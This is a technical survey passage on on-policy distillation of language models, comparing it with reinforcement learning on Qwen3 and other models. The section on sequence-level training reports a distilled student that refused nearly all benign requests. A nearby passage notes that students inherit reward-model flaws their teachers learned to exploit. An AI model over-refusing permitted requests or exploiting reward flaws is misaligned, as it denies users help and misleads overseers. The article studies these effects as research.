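In Thinking Machines' version, a training step starts with a prompt, such as "What is 17 × 6?" The student writes an answer by sampling from its own probabilities: "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 48, so the total is 108." The developer records the probability that the student gave each token.

The teacher then reads the student's answer and computes its own probability for each of the same tokens. It does not write anything. A language model can process existing text in a single pass, so the slow work of generation falls to the smaller model. The signal for each token is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

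signal = log P_T(token) − log P_S(token)

Invented numbers for three tokens show how it works.

| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60" | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.10 |
| "48" | 0.40 | 0.01 | −3.69 |
| "108" | 0.85 | 0.90 | +0.06 |

The algorithm then adjusts the student's weights to make tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely, in proportion to the size of the signal. It repeats the process with new prompts, which the updated student answers.

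The total of 108 is wrong, but its signal is positive because the teacher scores it given the 48 the student has already written, and 60 plus 48 is 108. Thinking Machines gives a real example in which a 4B student calculated how many ice cubes were in a hot frying pan without considering that they would melt. A 235B teacher penalised the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer.

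With RLVR, a program would compare 108 with 102 and return a reward of 0 for the whole answer. If other attempts at the problem had succeeded, the algorithm would make every token of this one less likely, including the correct "60". Correct steps become more likely again because they also appear in successful answers, but separating them from bad steps takes many attempts. On-policy distillation locates the mistake in a single attempt, and can do so before the student finishes writing. However, it depends on the teacher's probabilities, which can be wrong, whereas the program always grades the answer correctly.

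The average signal at a position is the negative of the reverse KL. In the sofa example, student B writes "ceiling" a third of the time and receives −2.80 for it, compared with +0.39 for "sofa" and +0.37 for "couch". B's average signal is −0.67, so its reverse KL is 0.67. The average reaches its maximum of zero only when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities.

### How distillation pursues the teacher's reward

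For each prompt x, RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where r is the reward, the average runs over responses y that π writes, π_ref is a reference model (normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning) and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. The exact solution behind DPO is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

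Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose the teacher is exactly this solution. Taking logarithms and rearranging recovers the reward from the teacher's probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the RLHF objective for a student π_S cancels the reference model and leaves

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_S ‖ π_ref ) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π_S ‖ π* )

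The first term on the right does not depend on the student, so minimizing the student's reverse KL to the teacher maximizes the left-hand side, which is the teacher's own RLHF objective. This optimizes the student for the reward used to train the teacher, without a reward model or human comparisons.

To check the arithmetic, suppose there are two possible responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. The ideal teacher then gives the better response a probability of 0.731 and achieves an objective of 0.620. A student that gives it a probability of 0.6 has an average reward of 0.600 and a penalty of 0.020, for an objective of 0.580. This is 0.040 below the maximum, which equals the student's reverse KL to the teacher.

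*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same connection in the opposite direction, starting from on-policy distillation. It inserts a reference model that cancels out and obtains reinforcement learning with log(π*/π_ref) as the reward and β equal to 1. This holds for any teacher and any reference, so it is a weak claim on its own. The log-ratio reflects human preferences only if preference training turned that reference into that teacher.

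### Where the equivalence is approximate

No real teacher is the exact optimum of a single reward. Qwen3-32B, for example, was trained on several kinds of reward for a limited number of steps. Distillation trains the student toward whatever reward the teacher's probabilities imply, including any flaw in a reward model that the teacher learned to exploit. The derivation also applies to each prompt separately, so it guarantees nothing about kinds of request missing from the distillation prompts.

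The KL penalty also has a different effect in distillation. When a developer runs RLHF on a small model, the penalty keeps the model close to its own earlier state, which protects abilities it already has. In distillation, the corresponding term keeps the student close to the teacher's earlier state, which is a larger model with knowledge and habits the student may lack. Part of the training signal therefore reflects the difference between a large base model and a small one, rather than human preferences.

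The derivation also concerns whole responses, while the training step above treats each token separately. An early token affects the sequence-level reverse KL through its own likelihood under the teacher and through how much student and teacher agree on the text that follows. The token-level method counts only the first effect. Thinking Machines tried including later tokens and found no improvement.

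Crediting each token with the signals of all the tokens after it can destabilise training. When Gu and colleagues used this method to minimise the sequence-level quantity, their student models increasingly produced empty answers and repeated phrases. To stabilise training, they had to compute the immediate part of each token's signal exactly, draw some of the text from the teacher's probabilities, and adjust for length.

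Strauss and colleagues explain such failures by a bias toward text on which the student and teacher easily agree. This bias favors answers that stop early, because they leave no further text to disagree on, and refusals, because they are short and formulaic. When they distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 prompts, half of them harmful, the sequence-level student refused nearly all the benign requests, although its teacher refused only 17.5% of them. Token-level students moved toward the teacher's refusal rates on both kinds of request. The sequence-level method follows the RLHF identity more faithfully but produced the worse assistant here, because the identity describes where a perfect student would end up, not how training proceeds.

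A teacher's probabilities can also be unreliable on text that it would not have written. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes how, after a student's mistake, the teacher's probabilities can split between carrying on and correcting the error. After "7 × 6 = 48", for instance, a good teacher might give substantial probability to "Wait". But if the student almost never samples "Wait" at that point, reverse KL does little to teach it the correction.

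### Going beyond the teacher's reward

If distillation contains a hidden reward, a developer can turn the reward up. Yang and colleagues multiply it by a factor λ and maximise

E[ λ · log( π* / π_ref ) ] − KL( π_S ‖ π_ref )

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary on-policy distillation. The best student for any λ has, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1,

log π_S = log π* + (λ − 1) · ( log π* − log π_ref )

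With λ above 1, the student moves past the teacher in the direction that training moved the teacher from the reference. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation, or ExOPD. In the two-response example, the reference gave the better response a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.731. A λ of 1.25 would raise the student's probability to 0.777, the same result as running RLHF with a penalty of 0.8 instead of 1.

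Researchers first tested ExOPD with a teacher and student of equal size. They trained a copy of Qwen3-4B on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then distilled it back into the original model. Before distillation, the student averaged 15.4% on four sets of competition problems and the teacher 46.0%. Ordinary on-policy distillation brought the student to 46.5%, and ExOPD with λ at 1.25 brought it to 48.0%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%, so stopping its training too soon does not fully explain the student's lead. With λ at 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Some tokens have spuriously large log-ratios, and a high λ encourages the student to exploit them.

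Yang and colleagues then used a larger sibling as the teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B in a later version that averages 59.7% on the same competitions.

| Student | Before training | SFT on teacher's text | On-policy distillation | ExOPD, λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.8 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4 | 35.1 | 42.6 | 45.3 |

Extrapolation adds two or three points, far less than the student gains by writing its own text. Neither student comes close to the teacher.

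The reference model in these runs was the student's starting point, which makes the reward less accurate. The ratio between the 30B teacher's and 1.7B student's token probabilities reflects both what the teacher learned in post-training and the other differences between a large model and a small one, and ExOPD amplifies both. Using the teacher from before reinforcement learning as the reference isolates what the teacher learned. Yang and colleagues could not obtain that earlier model for the 30B teacher, so they tested the idea with their own 4B teachers and a 1.7B student. The change improved ExOPD in both mathematics and code. However, developers often keep the required earlier model private, and running this larger reference takes more compute.

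All these experiments used rewards that a program can check. With a teacher trained on human preferences, raising λ would also amplify anything the teacher learned from its reward model's errors, so the gains in mathematics may not extend to an assistant's conversational behavior.

### Logits, tokenizers and truncation

All of these methods except SFT on the teacher's text need the teacher's probabilities. A company that sells access to a model may return only text, and outsiders can then do little more than fine-tune on it. A developer distilling from its own larger model has access to the probabilities.

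Comparing probabilities token by token also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. If the teacher treats "frying" as one token and the student writes it as "fry" and "ing", the teacher may give "fry" a very low probability even though the word is correct. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that mismatched tokenizers can penalise correct output in this way. Siblings usually share a tokenizer, so a larger sibling is a convenient teacher.

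The amount of data can also be a problem. With a vocabulary the size of Gemma 3's, the full probabilities for a 1,000-token answer would take up about half a gigabyte at two bytes per number. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) cites the storage and data transfer required as the reason to keep only the teacher's most probable tokens. Thinking Machines uses only the token that the student sampled, which requires little data and gives an estimate that is correct on average but noisy. Many developers use a small number of tokens per position, such as the 16 used in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026).

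Truncating the teacher's token probabilities can change what the student learns. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that under one common form of truncation, the best student assigns zero probability to every token that was dropped, as with Gemma 3's sampled targets. This does little harm if the teacher rarely uses those tokens.

Computing reverse KL over only the kept tokens is much worse. *ResOPD* (2026) shows that the loss is then lowest when the student puts roughly 63% of its probability on other tokens, even if the teacher puts almost none there. This happens because the sum ignores probability outside the kept tokens, so the student can lower the loss by moving probability there. If a developer kept only "sofa" and "couch" in the sofa example, the student would end up writing "ceiling" 64% of the time. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids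 this by grouping all the remaining tokens and comparing the student's total probability for the group with the teacher's.

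## Does distillation beat reinforcement learning when both are tried on the same small model?

Alibaba's Qwen team ran the most direct comparison, and distillation did much better than reinforcement learning. Other researchers have since changed the starting model, the teacher or how they counted cost, and have often found that reinforcement learning does better.

### Qwen3's experiment at 8B

The team took an 8B model that had already been through off-policy distillation and trained two copies of it further. One copy went through reinforcement learning and the other through on-policy distillation, both on mathematics and code prompts only. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives these results, in percent except for the last row:

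| | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| AIME 2024, solved at least once in 64 attempts | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| AIME 2025, solved at least once in 64 attempts | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
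| GPU hours | Not given | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning raised this model's scores by about 13 points on each AIME competition and 11 in programming. On-policy distillation raised them by 19 and 23 points on AIME and 18 in programming, in a tenth of the GPU hours. The team averaged scores over 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in a competition, so lucky samples are unlikely to explain the gap between the two methods. The released Qwen3-8B scores 76.0 and 67.3 on the same competitions, which suggests that the experiment was close to how Alibaba trained the released model.

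The team doesn't say how many steps the reinforcement learning ran for, which problems it used, or whether the score was still rising at the end. The run took 17,920 GPU hours, so it was a serious attempt, but poor settings would still exaggerate distillation's lead.

Both copies had also trained on a teacher's written answers before the experiment began, so it compares two ways to finish training a distilled model. It doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do for an 8B model that hadn't been distilled first.

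The Chinese company DeepSeek had made a comparison without that head start in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It ran reinforcement learning directly on a 32B Qwen base model, which then scored about 47% on AIME 2024. It also fine-tuned the same base model on text written by DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards, and that version scored 72.6%, a result the Qwen team also lists. This was off-policy distillation from a teacher with 671 billion parameters, and it gave early evidence that copying a much stronger model can beat reinforcement learning, though 32B is not small. Reinforcement learning can also take a model of that size above 47%. Qwen3-32B, which has a newer base model, scored 83.8% after a short round of SFT on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning.

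For alignment, the main limitation of the 8B experiment is that the team used no open-ended prompts and reported no scores for helpfulness, tone or the handling of harmful requests. In Qwen3-32B, the last training stage, general reinforcement learning, raised the thinking-mode score on Arena-Hard, a test of how well open-ended answers match human preferences, from 89.4 to 93.8. IFEval rose from 78.4 to 85.0, while AIME 2024 fell from 81.9 to 81.4. A comparison based on mathematics, code and science would detect almost none of that stage's benefit, so it can't show whether distillation is a good replacement for it.

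The experiment also lacks a third copy given only more off-policy distillation, which takes less compute because the student doesn't generate text during training. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) recommends this as a standard baseline. In its tests on students of up to 1.5B parameters, the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence explained substantially more of the variation in results than whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. Thinking Machines points to an 8B Qwen3 model that reached 86% on AIME 2024 through off-policy distillation from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, well above the 74.4% in Qwen's experiment. However, the teacher was different, and DeepSeek did not say how many prompts it used.

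### Charging for the teacher

The Qwen team does not say what its GPU hours include. The 1,800 hours for distillation almost certainly leave out the teacher's training, because reinforcement learning on the 8B model alone took 17,920 hours and both possible teachers are much larger. The 1,800 hours probably include the teacher's scoring of the student's answers, since that happens during distillation.

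On-policy distillation saved 16,120 GPU hours on the 8B model. A developer that trained a teacher for this one student would save compute overall only if the teacher's post-training took fewer GPU hours than that. Qwen3 has six students, mostly smaller than 8B, which together use 31.3 billion parameters per token, 3.9 times as many as an 8B model. If the savings grow in proportion to size, the limit for all six is about 63,000 GPU hours.

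Alibaba has not published the teachers' costs. For illustration, suppose that reinforcement learning on a 32B model costs four times as much as on an 8B model, or 71,680 GPU hours. The cost of one distilled 8B student then depends on how the developer accounts for the teacher:

| Who pays for the teacher | Teacher's share, GPU hours | With distillation added | Compared with reinforcement learning |
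|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because it exists already | 0 | 1,800 | 0.10 times |
| Six students of 8B, equally | 11,947 | 13,747 | 0.77 times |
| Qwen3's six students, by size | 18,321 | 20,121 | 1.12 times |
| One 8B student | 71,680 | 73,480 | 4.1 times |

This rough estimate leaves out the teacher's other three stages. It also leaves out the training of the model both copies started from, although a teacher generated the text used for that training. Still, the estimate shows how much of the tenfold saving depends on already having a teacher. A company that wanted only an 8B model would probably have spent less on reinforcement learning than on training a teacher and distilling from it, but it would have ended up with the weaker of the two copies.

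### Thinking Machines' replication

Thinking Machines repeated the distillation half of the experiment. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with solutions by QwQ-32B, which raised the model's AIME 2024 score to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts with four answers each, then raised the score to 70%.

They measured no other method that reached 70%. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) score had risen in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and they extended that trend to estimate that SFT would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. For reinforcement learning, they quoted Qwen's score and GPU hours instead of running it themselves. They judged, on what they call reasonable assumptions, that Qwen's run had used about as much compute as SFT on 2 million prompts would.

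The engineers measured compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. On-policy distillation took 0.82 × 10²⁰ for the student and 0.84 × 10²⁰ for the teacher's scoring. Continuing SFT to 2 million prompts would have taken 15 × 10²⁰ for the student, plus 34 × 10²⁰ for a teacher to write the solutions. On-policy distillation therefore needs about 9 times less compute if someone has already published the solutions, and 30 times less if the developer must generate them. When the solutions exist, the engineers put the reduction in GPU hours closer to 18 times, because a teacher can score many tokens in parallel. None of these figures includes training the teacher.

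The teacher in this run was Qwen3-8B, which did slightly better than Qwen3-32B, although the cost figures assume the larger model. Alibaba had used distillation to make Qwen3-8B from the same base model. So the replication shows that a base model can learn quickly from a finished version of itself, which may be easier than learning from a larger model.

Thinking Machines ran both methods in a separate experiment. It trained the 8B base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for the original base model. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation also used shorter answers and smaller batches, and the engineers estimate that it needed 50 to 100 times less compute overall. They explain that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while distillation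 only has to copy one that has already been found. Because the teacher first had to be trained with reinforcement learning, the complete process used more compute than reinforcement learning alone.

### The same budget for both methods

*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods at equal FLOPs. The researchers, mostly at Salesforce, first had a language model read 406 recent preprints on on-policy distillation. Seventy of these compared reinforcement learning with distillation from a teacher at least as large as the student. Three of the seventy claimed that distillation used less compute, but none of them measured it in FLOPs.

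Fewer training steps need not mean less compute, because distillation takes more operations per token. By their count, reinforcement learning with GRPO takes about 10 operations per student parameter for every token: 2 to write the token, 2 to recompute its probability and 6 to update the weights. Distillation takes the same operations plus 2 per teacher parameter. For a 1.7B student, that is 17 billion operations per token with GRPO and 81 billion with distillation from a 32B teacher. Students also learned to write longer and longer answers, often until they hit the length limit, which increased the compute for every step.

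The researchers trained Qwen3 base models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B with both distillation and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using the same prompts and eight responses to each. The teachers were finished Qwen3 models of 4B to 32B. GRPO generally reached higher accuracy for the same compute in both mathematics and code. In one test, GRPO brought a 4B student to 46.4% on a set of programming problems with 0.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Distillation from a 32B teacher brought the same student to at most 28.7%, with over 100 times as much compute.

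Liu and colleagues also looked for problems that should favor distillation. They grouped mathematics problems by how often a 1.7B student and a 4B teacher solved them in 32 attempts. On similar test problems, GRPO did better even when the student had been trained on problems that it always failed and the teacher usually solved. Distillation should have had the advantage there, because GRPO should have had almost nothing to reward, while the teacher could still grade every token. On unrelated competition problems, distillation reached a higher peak than GRPO in three of the eight groups, all of which the teacher was weak on.

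This is the best evidence against generalising from Qwen's result, but it also has weaknesses. Distillation can learn from one response per prompt, whereas GRPO needs several. When the researchers gave distillation only one, it beat GRPO in mathematics for the same compute, although the advantage disappeared in code and in mixed training. Requiring eight responses may therefore have been unfair to distillation. Counting FLOPs also makes the teacher's scoring look more demanding than it is in practice, as Thinking Machines notes about its own figures.

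The starting models also differed, since Qwen's 8B had already learned to reason from a teacher and most of these students were plain base models. But GRPO still did better when the researchers first fine-tuned some students on worked solutions. The length limit may matter more. In most runs, the researchers cut answers off at 7,168 tokens during training, while the Qwen team allowed up to 38,912 when it tested its models on AIME. A teacher that reasons at length would push a student toward answers that the limit cuts short. Liu and colleagues do not test this explanation directly.

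They did find one kind of teacher that worked reliably, a copy of the student that had already been trained with GRPO. A 4B student matched such a teacher's accuracy in mathematics with 50 times less compute than the teacher's training had used, which is close to Thinking Machines' estimate. GRPO-trained teachers of 8B and 14B were more accurate, but the student ended up slightly worse with them than with the 4B teacher.

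Distilling a copy of a model trained with reinforcement learning back into the original makes little sense for one skill, but it can combine several. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a 4B model in mathematics and another in code, then distilled both into a single student. This matched GRPO on the combined data with 42% less compute, including the compute used to train the two specialists. It is a clear win for distillation at 4B, but it requires reinforcement learning on the 4B model first.

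### What the student gets from the teacher

*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares distillation with SFT rather than with reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on up to 939,000 examples of instructions and responses, then used it to teach 1B, 3B and 8B Llama students with the same examples. With 10,000 examples, distillation beat SFT by up to 5 points, averaged over five tests. With the full set, the 8B student scored 51.5 with distillation and 51.6 with SFT. Distillation scored about 4 points higher with a different 70B teacher, which Meta had trained on more data and with RLHF.

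The group concludes that distillation helps when the teacher has knowledge that the student can't easily learn from the training data. Qwen's teachers fit that description, so part of distillation's lead at 8B may come from the reinforcement learning that Alibaba ran on larger models.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, suggest that the student may need no teacher at all. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a 4B teacher and found that almost all the learning came from tokens to which the student had given a low probability. The teacher's signal on those tokens was mostly negative. They then removed the teacher and gave a fixed penalty of −0.5 to the least probable fifth of the tokens in each answer. The student improved about as much as it had with distillation. A refined version, with larger penalties where the student was less certain, did much better than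 either distillation or GRPO:

| Qwen3-1.7B, average over three mathematics competitions | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, before training | 9.6 | 31.1 |
| Thinking off, GRPO | 24.8 | 54.4 |
| Thinking off, on-policy distillation | 22.2 | 54.4 |
| Thinking off, refined penalty without a teacher | 35.8 | 65.6 |
| Thinking on, before training | 35.2 | 71.1 |

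Given the last row, much of the gain may be long reasoning that the model already knew and had stopped using. Alibaba had distilled this model and taught it to reason at length, but Ding and Zhang switched its thinking mode off. Training without a teacher brought it back to roughly the accuracy it had with thinking on, and its answers became longer and contained more words such as "wait". Recovered reasoning can't explain most of Qwen's result, because the 8B model started at 55% on AIME 2024, far above the 29.1% that the finished Qwen3-8B scores with thinking off.

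Ding and Zhang also report that the teacher's signal on the final answer was often misleading. A 4B teacher encouraged 41% of wrong answers and discouraged 20% of correct ones. Some of this is expected, since a wrong answer can follow sensibly from a wrong calculation, as 108 did in the 17 × 6 example. But training only on the answers with misleading signals worked as well as training on the others, which is hard to explain if the student learns mainly from the teacher's judgement of each problem.

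Other results also suggest that students learn a general way of reasoning more than solutions to particular problems. When Thinking Machines distilled its reinforcement-trained 8B model using a single mathematics prompt, repeated 5,120 times, the student came close to the teacher on AIME 2024. In Liu, Li and colleagues' experiment on sorted problems, the distilled 1.7B students scored between 15% and 18% on unrelated competitions, whichever group of problems they had trained on, while the students trained with GRPO ranged from 11.9% to 20.5%. A student that mostly needs to learn a style of reasoning will gain quickly from distillation, then stop gaining unless the teacher can also pass on harder skills.

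### More reliable, or able to solve more problems?

The Qwen team also claimed that distillation expanded what the 8B model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. They measured this with pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. The evidence is weak because each competition has only 30 problems, and distillation added one solved problem in each. The score rose from 90.0 to 93.3 (27 to 28 problems) in one competition and from 83.3 to 86.7 (25 to 26 problems) in the other.

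The idea comes from a wider dispute about reinforcement learning. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In an invented example, a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average accuracy rises from 26% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 86% to 50% because the model now never solves the harder problem.

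Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models of 7B to 32B before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR makes a model find good solutions more often without teaching it new ones, and that distillation can add new ones from the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) confirmed the claim about RLVR in 1.5B and 3B models, where accuracy rose but the share of problems solved within many attempts (pass@k at large k) did not.

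An obvious objection is that a model that tries often enough may get the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked the written reasoning by hand on the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model could solve. For 24 of these 25 problems, at least one attempt was sound. They limit their claim to current methods and expect that longer training or richer tasks might produce new abilities.

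In Ding and Zhang's experiment, GRPO raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts from 31% to 54%, as much as distillation did. That counts against the view that reinforcement learning never widens what a small model can solve. But the original model might have caught up if given more than 32 attempts. It also solved 71% with thinking switched on and no further training, so GRPO could have restored an ability the model already had.

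Other evidence also weakens the claim that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight student-teacher pairs, with students of 1.5B and 1.7B parameters. On-policy distillation raised single-attempt accuracy in all eight. With the largest number of attempts, it raised the share of problems solved in both code pairs, both factual pairs and one mathematics pair, but lowered it in the other three mathematics pairs. For one 1.7B base model, the share solved within 1,024 attempts fell from 73.3% to 65.4%.

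Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the teacher is more accurate on every problem, because a training step that helps on some problems can hurt on others before the student has fully matched its teacher. The teachers may be another cause, since all four in mathematics had been trained with reinforcement learning. If that training had made them more reliable on a narrower range of problems, a student that copied them would tend to have a narrower range too. Yue and colleagues' contrast may therefore hold best for off-policy distillation, where a student trains on whole solutions that it would never have written.

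## When does a small model fail to learn from a larger teacher?

A stronger teacher sometimes produces a weaker student, which researchers call the capacity gap. Experiments suggest that a small student needs a small teacher mainly when training is short. Many treat this as a general rule, but that would mean Alibaba made a mistake in distilling a 0.6B model from one with at least 32B parameters. Several failures that look like weaknesses of small models also occur in larger students, or with teachers no bigger than the student, though factual knowledge is the main exception.

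### Does a small student need a small teacher?

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the best teacher is about 2.5 times as large as the student, based on the older GPT-2 and Pythia families. By that rule, a 0.6B student should have a 1.5B teacher, but Alibaba used one at least 50 times the student's size.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students of 143M to 12.6B parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They also found that improving the teacher helps the student up to a point and then makes it worse. The teacher's size mattered only because it affected how well the teacher predicted text. A large teacher with little training and a smaller one with more training produced equally good students if the two teachers had the same loss. The researchers therefore describe the gap as a gap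 in learning capacity, which covers both what a network can represent and how well training can find it. The KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved, so better teachers were harder to copy.

In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google's Gemma team tested whether longer training lets a student benefit from a larger teacher. The team trained a student with a small teacher and with a large one, for different numbers of tokens. The student had lower perplexity with the small teacher after short runs, but with the large teacher after long runs. The team suspects that a worse teacher has a regularising effect, keeping the student from fitting its training data too closely, and that in a short run this outweighs the better information from a stronger teacher.

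The team did not test that explanation separately, and perplexity is a poor measure of how a finished assistant behaves. Still, the reversal is evidence against using any fixed ratio of teacher size to student size, because the best teacher depends on how long the developer plans to train the student. Google trained Gemma 3 1B on 2 trillion tokens, far more than most researchers can afford for an experiment, so published studies may make small teachers look better than they would be in a commercial run.

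### Long solutions and small students

The best-known evidence for the capacity gap in reasoning comes from *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama assistants, from 0.5B to 70B parameters, for two epochs on worked solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison varied the style of reasoning, with long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview that explored several approaches and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B. The other varied the teacher's size, with solutions from Qwen2.5-72B or Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers trained only on problems that both teachers had solved correctly, and averaged each student's scores over five mathematics tests.

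| Student | Gain from long instead of short solutions | Gain from the 72B instead of the 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |

Every student up to 3B did worse when trained on long solutions than on short ones, while every larger student did better. The evidence against large teachers is weaker. Both 3B students did slightly better with the 72B teacher, although the paper summarises its finding as applying to models of 3B or less. Several differences are also tiny, and solving one more problem on AIME 2024, one of the five tests, raises a student's average by 0.7 points.

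Long solutions seem to have hurt students partly by teaching them to write overly long answers. After training on long solutions, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 3,385 tokens per answer, and in one example it repeated the same thoughts without ever stopping. After training on short solutions, it averaged 576 tokens. Mixing one long solution with every four short ones brought the average to 1,249 tokens and gave the best score, 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long ones alone.

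Even here, size is only part of the explanation. A 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size. Li, Yue and colleagues therefore suspect that small students often lack the background knowledge to follow them. The amount of training may matter too. Alibaba used distillation to teach Qwen3-1.7B to reason at length, and in Ding and Zhang's tests that model did far better at competition mathematics with its thinking mode on. So a model below 3B can learn long reasoning from a much larger teacher, though 7,500 problems may not be enough. Alibaba also started from a newer base model, which may have helped.

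### What a teacher has to add

In on-policy distillation, where the student writes the training text, a larger teacher can fail for reasons that have little to do with its size. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried different teachers with the same student, a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text by DeepSeek-R1.

| Teacher | How it was made | Effect on the 1.5B student |
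|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | The same recipe as the student, on a larger model | Little or none |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | R1-Distill-7B with further reinforcement learning | Large improvement |
| JustRL-1.5B | The student itself with further reinforcement learning | Closed over 80% of the gap to the teacher |

The two 7B teachers had opposite effects, so size cannot explain why the first failed. R1-Distill-7B scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B but was a much worse teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that a teacher must have learned something the student has not already seen in training, and that a higher score alone does not prove this. Liu, Ma and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their Llama experiments. When teacher and student had trained on the same examples, the distillation loss started low and never fell further.

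In a further experiment, distilling JustRL-1.5B from the version of itself that preceded reinforcement learning removed almost exactly what reinforcement learning had added. Distilling it from R1-Distill-7B did the same, although that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. So a developer that runs reinforcement learning on a small model and then distils it from a larger sibling could lose the gains from reinforcement learning.

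The teacher's way of reasoning must also be close enough to the student's. The researchers distilled Qwen3-1.7B-Base from two 4B teachers with broadly similar scores: the finished Qwen3-4B with thinking off, and the 4B base model after reinforcement learning. The second teacher consistently produced a better student. At each position in the student's text, the researchers also measured what share of the teacher's 16 most probable tokens were among the student's 16 most probable. This overlap was initially higher for the second teacher. The first teacher's overlap caught up later in training, but its student still performed worse.

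In successful runs, the overlap rose from about 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it barely changed. The tokens shared by the student and teacher held 97–99% of each model's probability, and training on them alone worked about as well as training on all 16 tokens. The student was mostly learning to choose better among tokens to which it already gave meaningful probability, which fits the earlier finding that students learn new things slowly under reverse KL.

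The failing 7B teacher's signals were still usually higher for correct answers. In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one incorrect student answer, its average signal was higher for the correct one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL-1.5B. The researchers suggest that the 7B teacher's signals on different tokens pushed the student in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they have not tested this.

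They found two ways to improve poor runs. First, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 responses by the finished Qwen3-4B before on-policy distillation from it. This student began with higher overlap and ended with higher accuracy than one that went straight to on-policy distillation. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, which the other student did not get, but the result supports the order Alibaba chose for Qwen3. Second, they used prompts like those in the teacher's post-training. Changing only the instruction about how to present the final answer helped. Using the same problems as the teacher's reinforcement learning also helped, but it made the student's writing less varied, so they recommend mixing in other problems. All their experiments were in mathematics.

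### Answers that never end

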